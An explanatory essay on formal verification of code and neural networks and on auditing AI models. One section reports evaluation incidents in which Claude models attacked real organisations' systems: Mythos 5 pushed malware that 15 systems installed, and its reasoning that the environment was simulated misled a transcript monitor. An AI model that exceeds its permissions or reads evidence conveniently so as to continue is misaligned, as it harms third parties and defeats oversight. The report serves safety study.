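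Dalrymple and colleagues describe one way testing could support much lower limits. Suppose two safeguards each miss at most one dangerous action in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both will miss the same action at most one time in a million. Developers can test each safeguard separately, which takes far fewer tests than checking directly for a one-in-a-million failure. But they also have to establish that the failures are independent, and two safeguards that rely on the same evidence may well fail together.

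### Trust earned through long use

Beckert and colleagues noted that users come to trust a system after years of service. Those years give old software evidence that no test suite can match, because they amount to an enormous number of trials under real conditions. For software that millions of people run every day, the limit of 3/*n* can become very small.

A language model can build up a similar record much faster if enough people use it, but it may not stay in service for long. Anthropic published its audit of Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and by 12 November it had published one for Mythos 5.2. When programmers patch an old program, most of the code stays the same, so most of its record still counts. Further training can change every weight, so a good record for one model is only indirect evidence about the next. Anthropic does use experience with earlier models as one of the four arguments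 in its risk report.

Long use also justifies trust only if someone notices the failures. Users complain when a program crashes, but they may not notice when a model exceeds its permissions. Anthropic's figure of fewer than 0.01% is useful because the company was looking for such behaviour. That rate would still allow up to 100,000 cases in a billion outputs, although most might do little harm.

### What Anthropic learned after the event

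In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during testing, several of its models had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records, as Axios reports in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). It reviewed about 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

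The search had missed some runs. In August, while assembling records for an outside investigation, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. It found no further cases of similar severity.

Anthropic published its assessment of the four incidents in September. In each one, the model had to retrieve secret data from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models worked for 10 to 34 hours and attacked real systems. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library from which programmers install code, and 15 real systems installed it.

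In July, Anthropic had said that the models appeared to think everything was part of the simulation, because they repeatedly wrote this in their reasoning. It withdrew that explanation in its September assessment. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had pursued the task recklessly. It found no sign that they had tried to hide what they did or had goals beyond the exercise.

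Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. It had seen milder forms of both faults, but had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. The new tests cover such situations. In one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These figures are hard to apply to real use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke the behaviour and the models were right that the test was a simulation.

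An earlier audit had also failed to settle a choice between two versions of Mythos 5. Anthropic had trained one version partly on exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible. The version trained without these exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than the usual variation between training runs. Staff found this version more pleasant to use, and Anthropic released it. The company is now reasonably confident that dropping the exercises was a mistake. Its tests had measured a difference in the right direction but were too imprecise to show that the difference mattered.

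The incidents also show how safeguards can fail together. Anthropic checked whether a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would have caught Mythos 5. When the monitor could read the model's reasoning, which kept repeating that the environment was simulated, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half. The reasoning that accompanied the model's harmful actions had also misled the monitor. Other safeguards did better, and the classifiers on the public version of Claude would have blocked all three incidents Anthropic tested them on.

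Partly because of these incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". An audit can be revised when new evidence arrives, whereas a proof about a fixed specification would have stayed valid and might never have covered the problem.

Anthropic believes that the four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Isolation is a single precise requirement, much like the barriers around the helicopter's camera software, and is far easier to check than a model's judgement. But isolation is not always an option. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions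 that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

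## Is there a specification to prove?

An auditor can examine a model without a complete specification, but the other three approaches all need one. Engineers can often recover a specification for legacy software, but not for a general-purpose model, because its developers never had a precise statement of everything it should do. People can still write useful properties for a network that does one narrow job.

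A specification can leave out some of what people want, as Cuoq's work on PolarSSL showed. But it has to define which outputs are acceptable for every input it covers, because a proof checker can't use judgement to fill a gap.

### Recovering what old code was for

Engineers who verify old code can consult its manuals, its tests and the people who use it. They can also rewrite existing tests, including fuzz tests, as general properties. They still have to choose what to prove and what to assume. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) illustrates this with a queue that several parts of a program use at once. An engineer might want to prove that the queue never corrupts memory, that items leave in the order they arrived, or that one stalled task can't hold up all the others. The engineer must also decide whether to assume the computer never runs out of memory. Each choice leads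 to a different theorem, but because people already use the queue, someone can usually say which theorem matters.

AI systems can draft such specifications, but the drafts sometimes describe the wrong program. Tolmach and Klaus report a test in which researchers asked Claude to specify how the database Etcd uses a method called Raft to keep its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the specification from the original Raft paper, which had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, the specifications in this test scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the code.

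Engineers can catch many of these errors by running the specification and the program on the same inputs and comparing the results. The comparison won't reveal a mistake that appears in both, so someone who knows the program's purpose still has to read the specification.

### Why training objectives and test sets fall short

A network's developers also write down what they want, as a training objective. For a network that detects pedestrians, the objective ranks one set of weights above another by average error. It doesn't determine which answers are unacceptable, and a low average can hide a few terrible mistakes. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe this as a mismatch between two fields. Formal verification typically uses true-or-false conditions, whereas machine learning uses costs and rewards.

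A test set is more exact, because each image has a correct answer. But a program could store those answers, output "no pedestrian" for every other image, and get a perfect score. To rule this program out, a specification has to cover images that nobody has labelled.

Robustness does this to some extent, because it covers every small change to a known image, including versions outside the data set. For the same reason, a network can't learn robustness from data alone, as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*.

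Some networks also have properties specific to their job. The engineers who designed the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance software required that if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not advise that there is no conflict. The network's inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so this requirement translates exactly into ranges of numbers and a condition on the output, though it is far from a complete account of good advice.

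Tasks for language models are rarely easy to specify precisely. *Specifications* (2024) distinguishes a description of what a task should accomplish from the information needed to check an answer, and argues that both are ambiguous for most such tasks. For example, if a tenant asks for a summary of a lease, the request doesn't specify which clauses matter or how to tell whether the summary is good enough.

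### OpenAI's Model Spec

Several AI companies now publish documents about how their models should behave. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) call them "model specs" in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, and list eight open problems in writing them. Judging by the name, these documents might supply the missing specification.

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) came close to treating OpenAI's Model Spec this way in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*. They divided it into 405 rules, each specifying when it applies and what the model must then do, which is the same form as a contract for a C function. But they left the rules in English because the document depends on distinctions between "may", "should" and "must", and on defaults and exceptions that formal languages tend to oversimplify.

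They then used a language model to search for conflicting rules. One rule is that a model transforming a text should change only what the user asked it to change. Another is that code people intend to run should typically have no syntax errors. These rules conflict when a user supplies code with a syntax error, asks for explanatory comments and wants only the code back. If the model fixes the error, it makes a change the user didn't ask for, but if it doesn't, the code won't run.

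The search produced 13 possible conflicts, and the researchers confirmed five. OpenAI responded positively and began internal discussions. A person can work around a conflict between two rules. But if both rules were formal requirements, no model that might receive a request where they conflict could satisfy both, so there could be no valid proof that it does.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between values. Where the models disagreed most, violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as common. The researchers attribute this partly to contradictions and ambiguities in the specifications. Xie and colleagues caution that models may also disagree because their developers trained them differently, and that a contradiction stays hidden if every model resolves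 it the same way.

OpenAI doesn't present its Model Spec as something to prove. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that parts of the document are lists of considerations to balance, "without pretending there is a single mechanical rule". For example, a model should avoid irreversible actions and unpleasant surprises, but weigh this against finishing the task quickly and well. OpenAI also doesn't expect explicit rules to ever capture everything that matters about a model's behaviour.

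The October 2026 revision of the Model Spec, which OpenAI describes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, puts more weight on judgement in situations that a model's instructions don't address. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the new text, which warns against following instructions only literally and against privately deciding what someone "really" wants. A proof can only show that a model meets conditions somebody has written down, so it can't cover this part of the standard.

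### Which inputs count as realistic?

People may know what a network should do but be unable to define the inputs for which it should do it. The annual verification competition states its problems in a language called VNN-LIB. Cordeiro and colleagues found that version 1.0 could describe only one network at a time and had no formal semantics. In that version, a robustness condition that fits on one line of mathematics took a couple of thousand lines for a small image classifier.

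Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) address most of these problems in *VNN-LIB 2.0*. The new version has an exact grammar and meaning, which they checked in a theorem prover. Specifications can also refer to several networks or to the layers inside one, and users must state which kind of numbers they mean, so a solver can't silently replace floating-point numbers with real ones.

Roy and colleagues' list omits the problem of realistic inputs. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 levels of brightness, and nearly all of them look like static, which nobody needs a classifier to handle in any particular way. A useful specification would cover only the images the network might receive, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that in most cases this set has no precise mathematical definition.

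The usual compromise is to cover a small region around each image in the training data. A theorem about a pedestrian detector may then cover a huge number of faint distortions of a training photograph but not a new photograph of the same street taken one step to the left. Two newer specification languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, let engineers refer directly to a data set instead of copying it into the specification, which is much more convenient, but the data set is still a list of examples. Engineers could train a second network to recognise realistic images, but the theorem would then also depend on that network's accuracy.

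If a network represents "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, verifiers usually allow every number in between because that is easier to handle. They may then report a counterexample at 0.97, a value no real input can have. Engineers can restrict each such input to 0 or 1, but twenty of these inputs have more than a million possible combinations.

### Inferring properties from older algorithms

If nobody can write the properties down, software might be able to infer them from systems that people already trust. Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* with a tool called SpecTRA. One network they studied was Pensieve, which chooses the quality of each four-second piece of a streamed video from six options, ranging from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second. The video stalls if the bitrate is too high, and the picture is needlessly poor if it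 is too low.

Engineers had already written conventional algorithms for this job. The researchers recorded what two of them did on 128 network traces, which are records of changing connection speeds. SpecTRA then took four steps:

1. It divided the possible situations into small boxes, according to how much video was waiting in the buffer and how long the last three downloads had taken.
2. It kept the boxes in which it had enough observations of both algorithms.
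3. It discarded any box in which the two algorithms between them had used all six qualities, because such a box gives no guidance.
4. It grouped neighbouring boxes, drew one larger box around each group, and allowed only the qualities that either algorithm had chosen there.

This took less than 30 seconds and produced 30 properties. For example, when the buffer holds 4 to 5 seconds of video and recent downloads have been slow, the network must choose one of the two lowest qualities. That agrees with common sense, because a higher quality would risk a stall.

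The mined properties covered far more of the conventional algorithms' behaviour than earlier properties that experts had written by hand. On new traces, the mined properties applied to 96% of situations for one algorithm and 59% for the other, compared with 1% and 7% for the expert properties. Neither set had a clear advantage for the Pensieve networks, where the mined properties applied to between 13% and 26% of situations, depending on the network's size, and the expert properties to between 13% and 25%. The properties in the 2023 verification competition applied to none of the situations recorded for the conventional algorithms, which is a good reason to ask what a "proved" benchmark result covers.

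Chaudhary and colleagues then checked three sizes of Pensieve with α,β-CROWN, the verifier that later won the 2026 competition:

| Version of Pensieve | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 22 | 6 |
| Large | 1 | 28 | 1 |

No version satisfied the whole set. At least some of the counterexamples look like real faults. In one, the buffer held a single piece of video and the last download had been slow, yet the large network selected the highest quality, where the simpler of the conventional algorithms would have selected the lowest.

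On the recorded test traces, however, the networks satisfied the mined properties in 97% to 99% of the cases where they applied. The verifier checks every combination of values inside a box, including combinations that never appeared in the traces, and a single violation refutes a property. Some refutations may therefore involve situations that never occur.

The mined properties also probably don't always describe what people want. One of the two conventional algorithms violated them in 13% of the cases the properties covered, more often than Pensieve did. SpecTRA's larger boxes can include situations where that algorithm had done something else. People use networks like Pensieve because they perform better on average than the older algorithms, so a rule that allows only what those algorithms did could forbid an improvement or require a mistake that they share.

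The properties can also miss faults. Other researchers had found that Pensieve systematically avoided two of the six video qualities, and that reintroducing them improved performance. A network could avoid both qualities and still obey the rule about a nearly empty buffer.

Chaudhary and colleagues describe the properties they mine as guidance, not strict requirements. A mined property records what trusted systems commonly do, and someone who understands the task has to decide whether that behavior is also what people want. An engineer can read 30 short rules and make that decision. The method is much less useful for a general assistant, because no older algorithm does the same job.

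### Specifying the whole system

When a component is too hard to specify, Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behavior of the whole system instead. Nobody can write an exact condition that separates people from every other object a car's camera might see. It is much easier to require that a moving car keep a minimum distance from any object, and this requirement can be written without referring to the network.

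*Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (2018) describes how to check such a requirement for a car with automatic emergency braking. A verifier first analyzes the car with two imaginary versions of its obstacle-detecting network, one that is always right and one that is always wrong. It sets aside situations where the car is unsafe even with the first, because the fault lies elsewhere, and those where the car is safe even with the second, because the network makes no difference. A second tool then searches the remaining situations for images that make the real network fail.

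Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and can slow by 8 metres per second every second. It needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If an obstacle appears 20 metres ahead, no detector can prevent a collision. If it appears 100 metres ahead, the network can miss it for up to 3.75 seconds without causing one. The network therefore only has to report the obstacle before the gap falls to 25 metres, which is a much weaker requirement than perfect recognition.

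To turn this into a proof about the car, engineers still have to link the road to the network's numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues divide such a proof into three parts. In the braking example, engineers would have to prove that:

- the network meets some condition on its numerical inputs and outputs;
- any network that meets this condition detects real obstacles in time;
- any car with such a detector stops in time.

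The calculation above covers most of the last part. The middle part needs an exact definition of which arrays of pixels show an obstacle, which nobody could write in the first place. A specification of the whole system shows how well the network has to perform, but doesn't define what it has to recognise.

Engineers can avoid this if a trusted instrument measures the distance directly, because a gatekeeper can then use the measurement and ignore the network's output. Seshia and colleagues also propose that the car monitor its assumptions about its surroundings while it drives. They concede that for a car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list everything that matters. If the verifier allows for every possible behaviour of other drivers, it will raise so many false alarms that the results are useless.

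### Can anyone write down the rules of the world?

Andrew Dickson took this difficulty further in 2024, arguing that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like the complete formal rules such proofs would need. He gave the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they had not proved that it would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

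Biology is harder still. Dickson thought that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect someone would require simulating their whole body over several years. In 2022, researchers could simulate 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. He added that nobody would know whose mind to model for a chatbot that might spread misinformation.

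Omohundro replied that people do have a complete formal understanding of the physics of everyday life. He pointed to the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity, which cover energies far above those of any chemical reaction. Engineers have models of fluids, materials and circuits, tested by experiment and grounded in this physics, and researchers have begun to write such models in Lean. He also repeated that people can design systems that are easy to model.

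Another participant in the discussion objected that knowing the basic laws doesn't make them usable. Physicists rely on experiments to choose their approximations, and could not have used the basic equations alone to predict in detail how water freezes. A defender of Omohundro's point answered that physicists generally know what each approximation leaves out and can do a more accurate calculation if they need one.

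This dispute is mostly about the world model, but even a perfect model of physics wouldn't supply the specification. If a simulator could predict the movement of every atom after a chatbot answers, people would still have to decide whether the answer had misled the reader. The same difficulty arises without physics. One participant asked how anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. The proof would have to cover every other system the program might contact and every way the program might harm it.

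Omohundro's approach works best where people can state the harm exactly. He said in the discussion that he was focusing on protecting infrastructure from AI attacks, with requirements such as not leaking cryptographic keys. This goal is much narrower than proving that an assistant does no harm.

### What would correspond to "no memory error"?

No program should read past the end of an array, so Cuoq could verify PolarSSL while largely ignoring its purpose. The ACAS Xu rule about approaching aircraft, by contrast, makes sense only for that system. If all networks shared a minimum requirement like Cuoq's, engineers could prove something valuable about a model without first agreeing on everything it should do.

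As with legacy code, engineers can try to prove that the code that runs a network has no memory errors. This specification is easy to state, but proving it has little value because a network can steer an aircraft into a collision even when that code is flawless. Apart from numerical faults such as overflow, no standard defines what counts as an error in a set of weights regardless of the network's purpose.

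Robustness, the requirement that small changes to an image not change its label, is closer to a specification because it applies regardless of what the labels mean. But someone has to choose how large a change to allow and around which images. It also can't hold everywhere, because any classifier that uses more than one label must have inputs where a tiny change switches the label. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a newer version of the property that permits such switches where the network is unsure. In language, a small change often should alter the answer, such as adding the word "not".

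Engineers could also require that a compressed network give nearly the same answers as the original. They would not have to specify what the network is for, and VNN-LIB 2.0 can express the requirement directly because it handles several networks at once. But the compressed network would have to reproduce the original's mistakes. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) raises fairness as another property that people might verify of a learned model itself. They would first have to decide which differences between individuals should count, and the answer depends on whether the model is used for loans or medical diagnoses.

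For AI agents, perhaps the best candidate for a specification is that the system never uses a file, account or website outside its permissions. Permissions vary from user to user, but hardly anyone wants an agent to exceed them, whatever the task. The seL4 kernel already enforces a rule of this kind for ordinary programs. But this is a property of the software around the network. It doesn't restrict what an agent does with the permissions it has, so an agent allowed to send emails can still send a disastrous one.

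### How to find out

Researchers could test how much of a general model's intended behaviour people can specify by giving two independent teams the same sample of rules from the Model Spec and asking each to write formal conditions for them. They could then apply both sets of conditions to new conversations and compare the results with human judges' verdicts. If the teams agreed with each other and with the judges on most rules, general models would have much more of a specification than they now appear to have. If they agreed only on matters such as output format, proofs could cover only those matters.

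Researchers could test a definition of realistic inputs in a similar way. They would publish the definition before anyone collected the next set of photographs, then check whether it accepted nearly all of them while still excluding static. Opponents could also try to build a harmful model that meets every condition in a proposed specification, just as a function that returns 0, 1, 2 and so on met Heiser's incomplete specification of sorting.

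## Would cheaper proofs be enough?

Even with a good specification, someone has to write the proof, and for most existing software that used to take far more skilled labour than anyone would pay for. The proof of the seL4 kernel took about twenty person-years, even though the kernel's designers had planned it with proof in mind. In autumn 2026, AI systems began to write much longer proofs about code that nobody had designed to be proved. If labour is also the main obstacle for trained networks, the same systems might remove that obstacle.

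### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a formal-methods company.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source software. Each library comes with small test programs that pass any string of bytes to some part of the library, such as the function that reads an XML file. The fuzzer has no correct outputs to compare results against, so it only detects crashes, memory errors and failed assertions (checks that programmers put in the code).

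A test like this becomes a specification if "every input the fuzzer tried" changes to "every input". The researchers automated the conversion, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), and Claude then wrote the proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs establish that for each of 239 entry points and any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

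Nobody had to reconstruct what each library was for, and that kind of reconstruction had taken Beckert and colleagues a lot of work on PikeOS. The tradeoff is that the theorem is weak, as with Cuoq's result about PolarSSL. It also covers only the code that the test programs can reach.

The theorem prover Rocq checked the proofs, which are enormous. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, puts the total at 180 million lines, and OpenNET adds that a binary of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the total at a billion lines, so these figures are only good for rough estimates.

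Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. Because of one bug in the XML library libexpat, certain inputs could cause writes past the end of a buffer. Anthropic reports that some had gone undetected for years. A fuzzer can run for a long time without hitting the one input that causes a crash, but a proof must cover every input, so it can't succeed until someone fixes the code.

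For some code, the researchers checked more than whether it crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, conforms to the published standard for its data format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python in Rust and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of how Python behaves. As a check, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both the interpreter and real Python. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 disagreements were all known edge cases.

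### The binaries people actually run

The library proofs don't cover problems caused by several threads running at once, dynamic linking (loading shared code when a program starts) or faulty hardware. They are also for RISC-V processors, while most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM. Anthropic notes this in its own write-up, as does Leip (2026) in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*.

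The gap matters because the theorems are about machine code, which differs between processors. The researchers had also used musl, a simple version of the standard C library, while most Linux computers use the more elaborate glibc. Leip compares their versions of a function that checks whether two pieces of text are the same. The musl version for RISC-V has 14 instructions and 4 jumps, while the glibc version that Leip's team had to handle has 316 instructions and 45 jumps because programmers optimised it by hand for recent processors.

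Leip's team at Zellic, a security company, started in mid-September 2026 with its partner V12. By 30 October they had a checked proof about a complete x86 program that uses glibc, from when Linux starts it to when it exits. The theorem assumes one particular processor model, allows the program to crash during start-up before reaching its own code, and leaves out threads and dynamic linking. Still, moving from a convenient processor to a common one took weeks, which suggests that most of these limits are temporary.

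### Signal's encryption, down to the machine code

Google DeepMind proved a much stronger result about a single piece of software, libsignal. It is the reference implementation of the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in the Signal app, WhatsApp and Google Messages. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes a system that proved several of the protocol's main guarantees for libsignal's compiled code.

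One AI agent writes specifications in the language Lean under human guidance. Other agents search for proofs on their own, and Lean's small core program accepts a proof only if it establishes the specification that people approved. The proofs cover the handshake, in which two people agree on a secret key, and the "ratchet", which keeps replacing the keys as the two exchange messages. The guarantees include forward secrecy, meaning that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages, and post-compromise security, meaning that a conversation can become private again after an attacker has had access to it.

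The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, though the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives a figure of over three million. The result depends on about 26,000 unproved lines, which contain the specifications and a description of what each ARM instruction does. A mistake in them could make the theorem worthless, but reviewing 26,000 lines is realistic.

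*Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a *Wired* report that the project took four weeks. DeepMind found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it examined. When the researchers ran the system on old versions of Signal with known flaws, it identified the flaws and showed that those versions could not pass. This helps check the specification, because a specification that was too weak might have let the old versions through.

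The proofs cover a small test program that uses libsignal for one-to-one conversations, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains. Other parts of the library, and the app around it, remain unproved. But the code the proofs cover is unchanged from what Signal's programmers wrote. DeepMind could also build on decades of work by cryptographers on how to define terms like "forward secrecy".

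### Which of the old obstacles remain

Fisher and colleagues' 2017 advice against verifying existing code now looks out of date, at least for properties as clear as these. Beckert and colleagues' complaints about the volume of proof text and the constant need for human help are also much weaker now.

Their complaint about specifications still stands. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, think the bottleneck is now specifying and modelling the software. Baumann and colleagues already suspected this in 2012. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) show how easily errors in specifications go unnoticed. They used AI agents to audit 161 specifications that other researchers use to test AI provers, and found arguable errors in 80 of them. The maintainers accepted every one of these findings.

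CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, is old software with no precise definition. In practice, "Python" means whatever CPython does. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions line by line into Lean. They tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before the AI proved things about it. A second AI agent had to approve the work.

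By 9 November they had 4,071 approved functions and 18,898 theorems and lemmas, covering 16% of CPython. The work also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of which describe ways ordinary Python code can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. But the theorems are about the copies, and the only evidence that a copy matches the original is testing. DeepMind and Anthropic avoided this weakness by working on the machine code itself.

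A trained network has an advantage over CPython here, because its weights and the operations that use them already define mathematically what it computes, apart from rounding. Nobody needs to write a separate definition that might not match the network. But it is as hard as before to write down what the network *should* compute.

### What a proof about code can lean on

Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal have worked on both sides of the comparison. They co-wrote the library study and the paper on compact proofs, which proved how often small transformers pick the largest of four numbers. The two kinds of proof start from very different material.

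Consider a program that reads a file made up of records. Each record starts with one byte that gives the length *L* of the rest of the record. The program keeps its current position *p* in a file of *n* bytes and repeats these steps:

1. If *p* = *n*, stop.
2. Read the length *L* at position *p*.
3. If *L* > *n* − *p* − 1, the record would run past the end of the file, so report an error and stop.
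4. Otherwise read the record and move *p* forward by 1 + *L*.

The invariant is *p* ≤ *n*. It holds at the start, when *p* = 0. In each round, step 1 ensures that *p* < *n*, so the program can safely read the length. Step 3 ensures that the new position, *p* + 1 + *L*, is at most *n*. The program therefore never reads past the end of a file, whatever the file's length or contents.

The argument is short because almost none of the program's history matters to it. A file of 1,000 records could have reached its current position in a huge number of ways, but the argument only requires that *p* ≤ *n*. It also helps that the programmer wanted the property to be true. Step 3 exists to prevent the error that the theorem rules out, and someone who forgot it can add it without changing the rest of the program.

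Real libraries are much messier than this, but they consist of functions, loops and data structures that people designed, and much of that structure survives in the compiled code. Weights have no designed parts. Ekaterina Komendantskaya, who works on verifying neural networks, drew this contrast in 2020. Although a network's layers resemble rounds of a loop, each layer has its own weights, so an argument about one rarely carries over to the next.

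Forgetting also does more harm in a network, because bounds become loose when a verifier ignores how the units depend on one another. Gross and colleagues tightened their bounds with an explanation that was only approximately true, so their proof had to allow for an error at each step. The check in step 3 of the file reader holds exactly, so it passes no error to later steps.

Some parts of networks do behave like designed code. An image network often applies the same small filter at every position in the picture, and a language model uses the same weights for every word it reads. An argument about one position can then cover all of them, much as a loop invariant covers every iteration. Xie and Alanwar's result has this form. It shows that uncertainty in one kind of model settles at a fixed level, however long the text is.

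A network performs the same operations on every pass, follows no pointers, and may have no branches other than its ReLU units. An AI system that can prove that an XML parser never crashes should therefore be able to prove the same about the code that runs a network easily, but this proof would not show that the network's answers are correct.

The best reason for optimism is that a proof doesn't have to make sense to people. Nobody will read the 600,000 lines about one binary, for example. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for explanations they can understand, which may exclude most of the explanations that would work. An AI prover might find thousands of strange facts about a network's weights that together prove a theorem, even if each fact is useless to a human reader.

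A prover can find such facts only if they exist. Gross and colleagues suspect that the full calculation is often the shortest explanation of why the small errors in their models stay small. AI reduces the work of finding and writing each line of a proof, but it can't shorten a proof that has to be long.

### What the complexity results establish

Guy Katz and colleagues, who verified the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks in 2017, also showed that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A counterexample is an input in the permitted region that produces a forbidden output, and verifying the network means showing that none exists. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly. A fast method for one such problem would give a fast method for all of them, including many famous problems in scheduling and logic.

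The proof works by disguising a logic puzzle as a network. In the puzzle, each variable is true or false, and every one of *m* conditions must hold, for example "*a* or *b* or not *c*". Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then this small circuit outputs 1 when the example condition holds and 0 when it doesn't:

1 − ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*)

The network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which would allow half-true answers. The earlier two-ReLU circuit for the distance between an input and 0.5 rules these out, because its output reaches 0.5 only when the input is exactly 0 or 1. The network adds up one circuit for each of the *m* conditions and one distance circuit for each of the *n* variables. The total can reach *m* + *n*/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every condition holds. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach this value could therefore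 solve any such puzzle quickly.

By contrast, a counterexample is always easy to check. If someone specifies which ReLU units are on and which are off, the network becomes a linear formula, and standard software can quickly find whether any input with that pattern is a counterexample.

A true property of a neural network is not guaranteed to have a short proof, and most theorists expect that some have none in any proof system. A better prover would not help for networks with those properties.

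NP-completeness doesn't show that verifying large networks is hopeless, since the same reasoning would have ruled out the library proofs. Verifying software in general is even harder than NP-complete problems, because it is undecidable for the same reason as the halting problem. The 64 MB limit makes the library questions answerable in principle, but only by a search that no computer could finish. Claude still proved the theorems, because programmers don't write libraries to encode hard puzzles.

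Results of this kind are about the worst case. They rule out a verifier that is fast on every network, unless all NP-complete problems turn out to be easy, but they don't show how hard it is to verify the networks that training actually produces. In practice, verifiers now settle the ACAS Xu questions quickly but still have trouble with small vision transformers.

The benefit of easier proofs depends on how the work grows with the size of the network. If it grows in proportion, cutting the work to a thousandth lets the same amount of computation verify a network a thousand times larger. If each extra split doubles the number of cases, the same reduction allows only about ten more splits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

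### How many lines would a network need?

The library study invites a rough calculation. A proof of 600,000 lines for 18,000 instructions comes to about 33 lines per instruction. (The seL4 proof has about 27 lines per line of C, each of which usually compiles to several instructions.) If every weight in a network needed as many lines as an instruction, the totals would be:

| Network | Weights | Lines of proof at 33 per weight |
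|---|---|---|
| One ACAS Xu network | 13,000 | 430,000 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 4.6 billion |
| Llama 70B | 70 billion | 2.3 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 93 trillion |

The figure for Llama 70B is about 13,000 times the length of all the library proofs combined. That would be expensive, but it might become affordable if proofs kept getting cheaper.

The calculation is wrong, however, because weights are data, not instructions. A shop's program may look up prices in a table with a million entries, but the proof that it never crashes doesn't need a line for each price. Likewise, the code that runs a network can be short no matter how many weights it reads. So 33 lines per weight is far too many for the property that Claude proved about the libraries.

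The values in the table do matter for a property of the network's answers. But the number of weights is still a poor guide, as the 2026 competition results for VGG-16 and the much smaller vision transformers showed.

What the proof has to keep track of makes a bigger difference. Suppose some small network has a proof of 600,000 lines, and engineers then build one ten times as large:

| What the proof has to deal with | Lines for the larger network |
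|---|---|
| Only the code that runs the network | 600,000 |
| Each weight once | 6 million |
| Every pair of weights | 60 million |
| Twice as many cases for each new unit, with only 20 such units | 629 billion |

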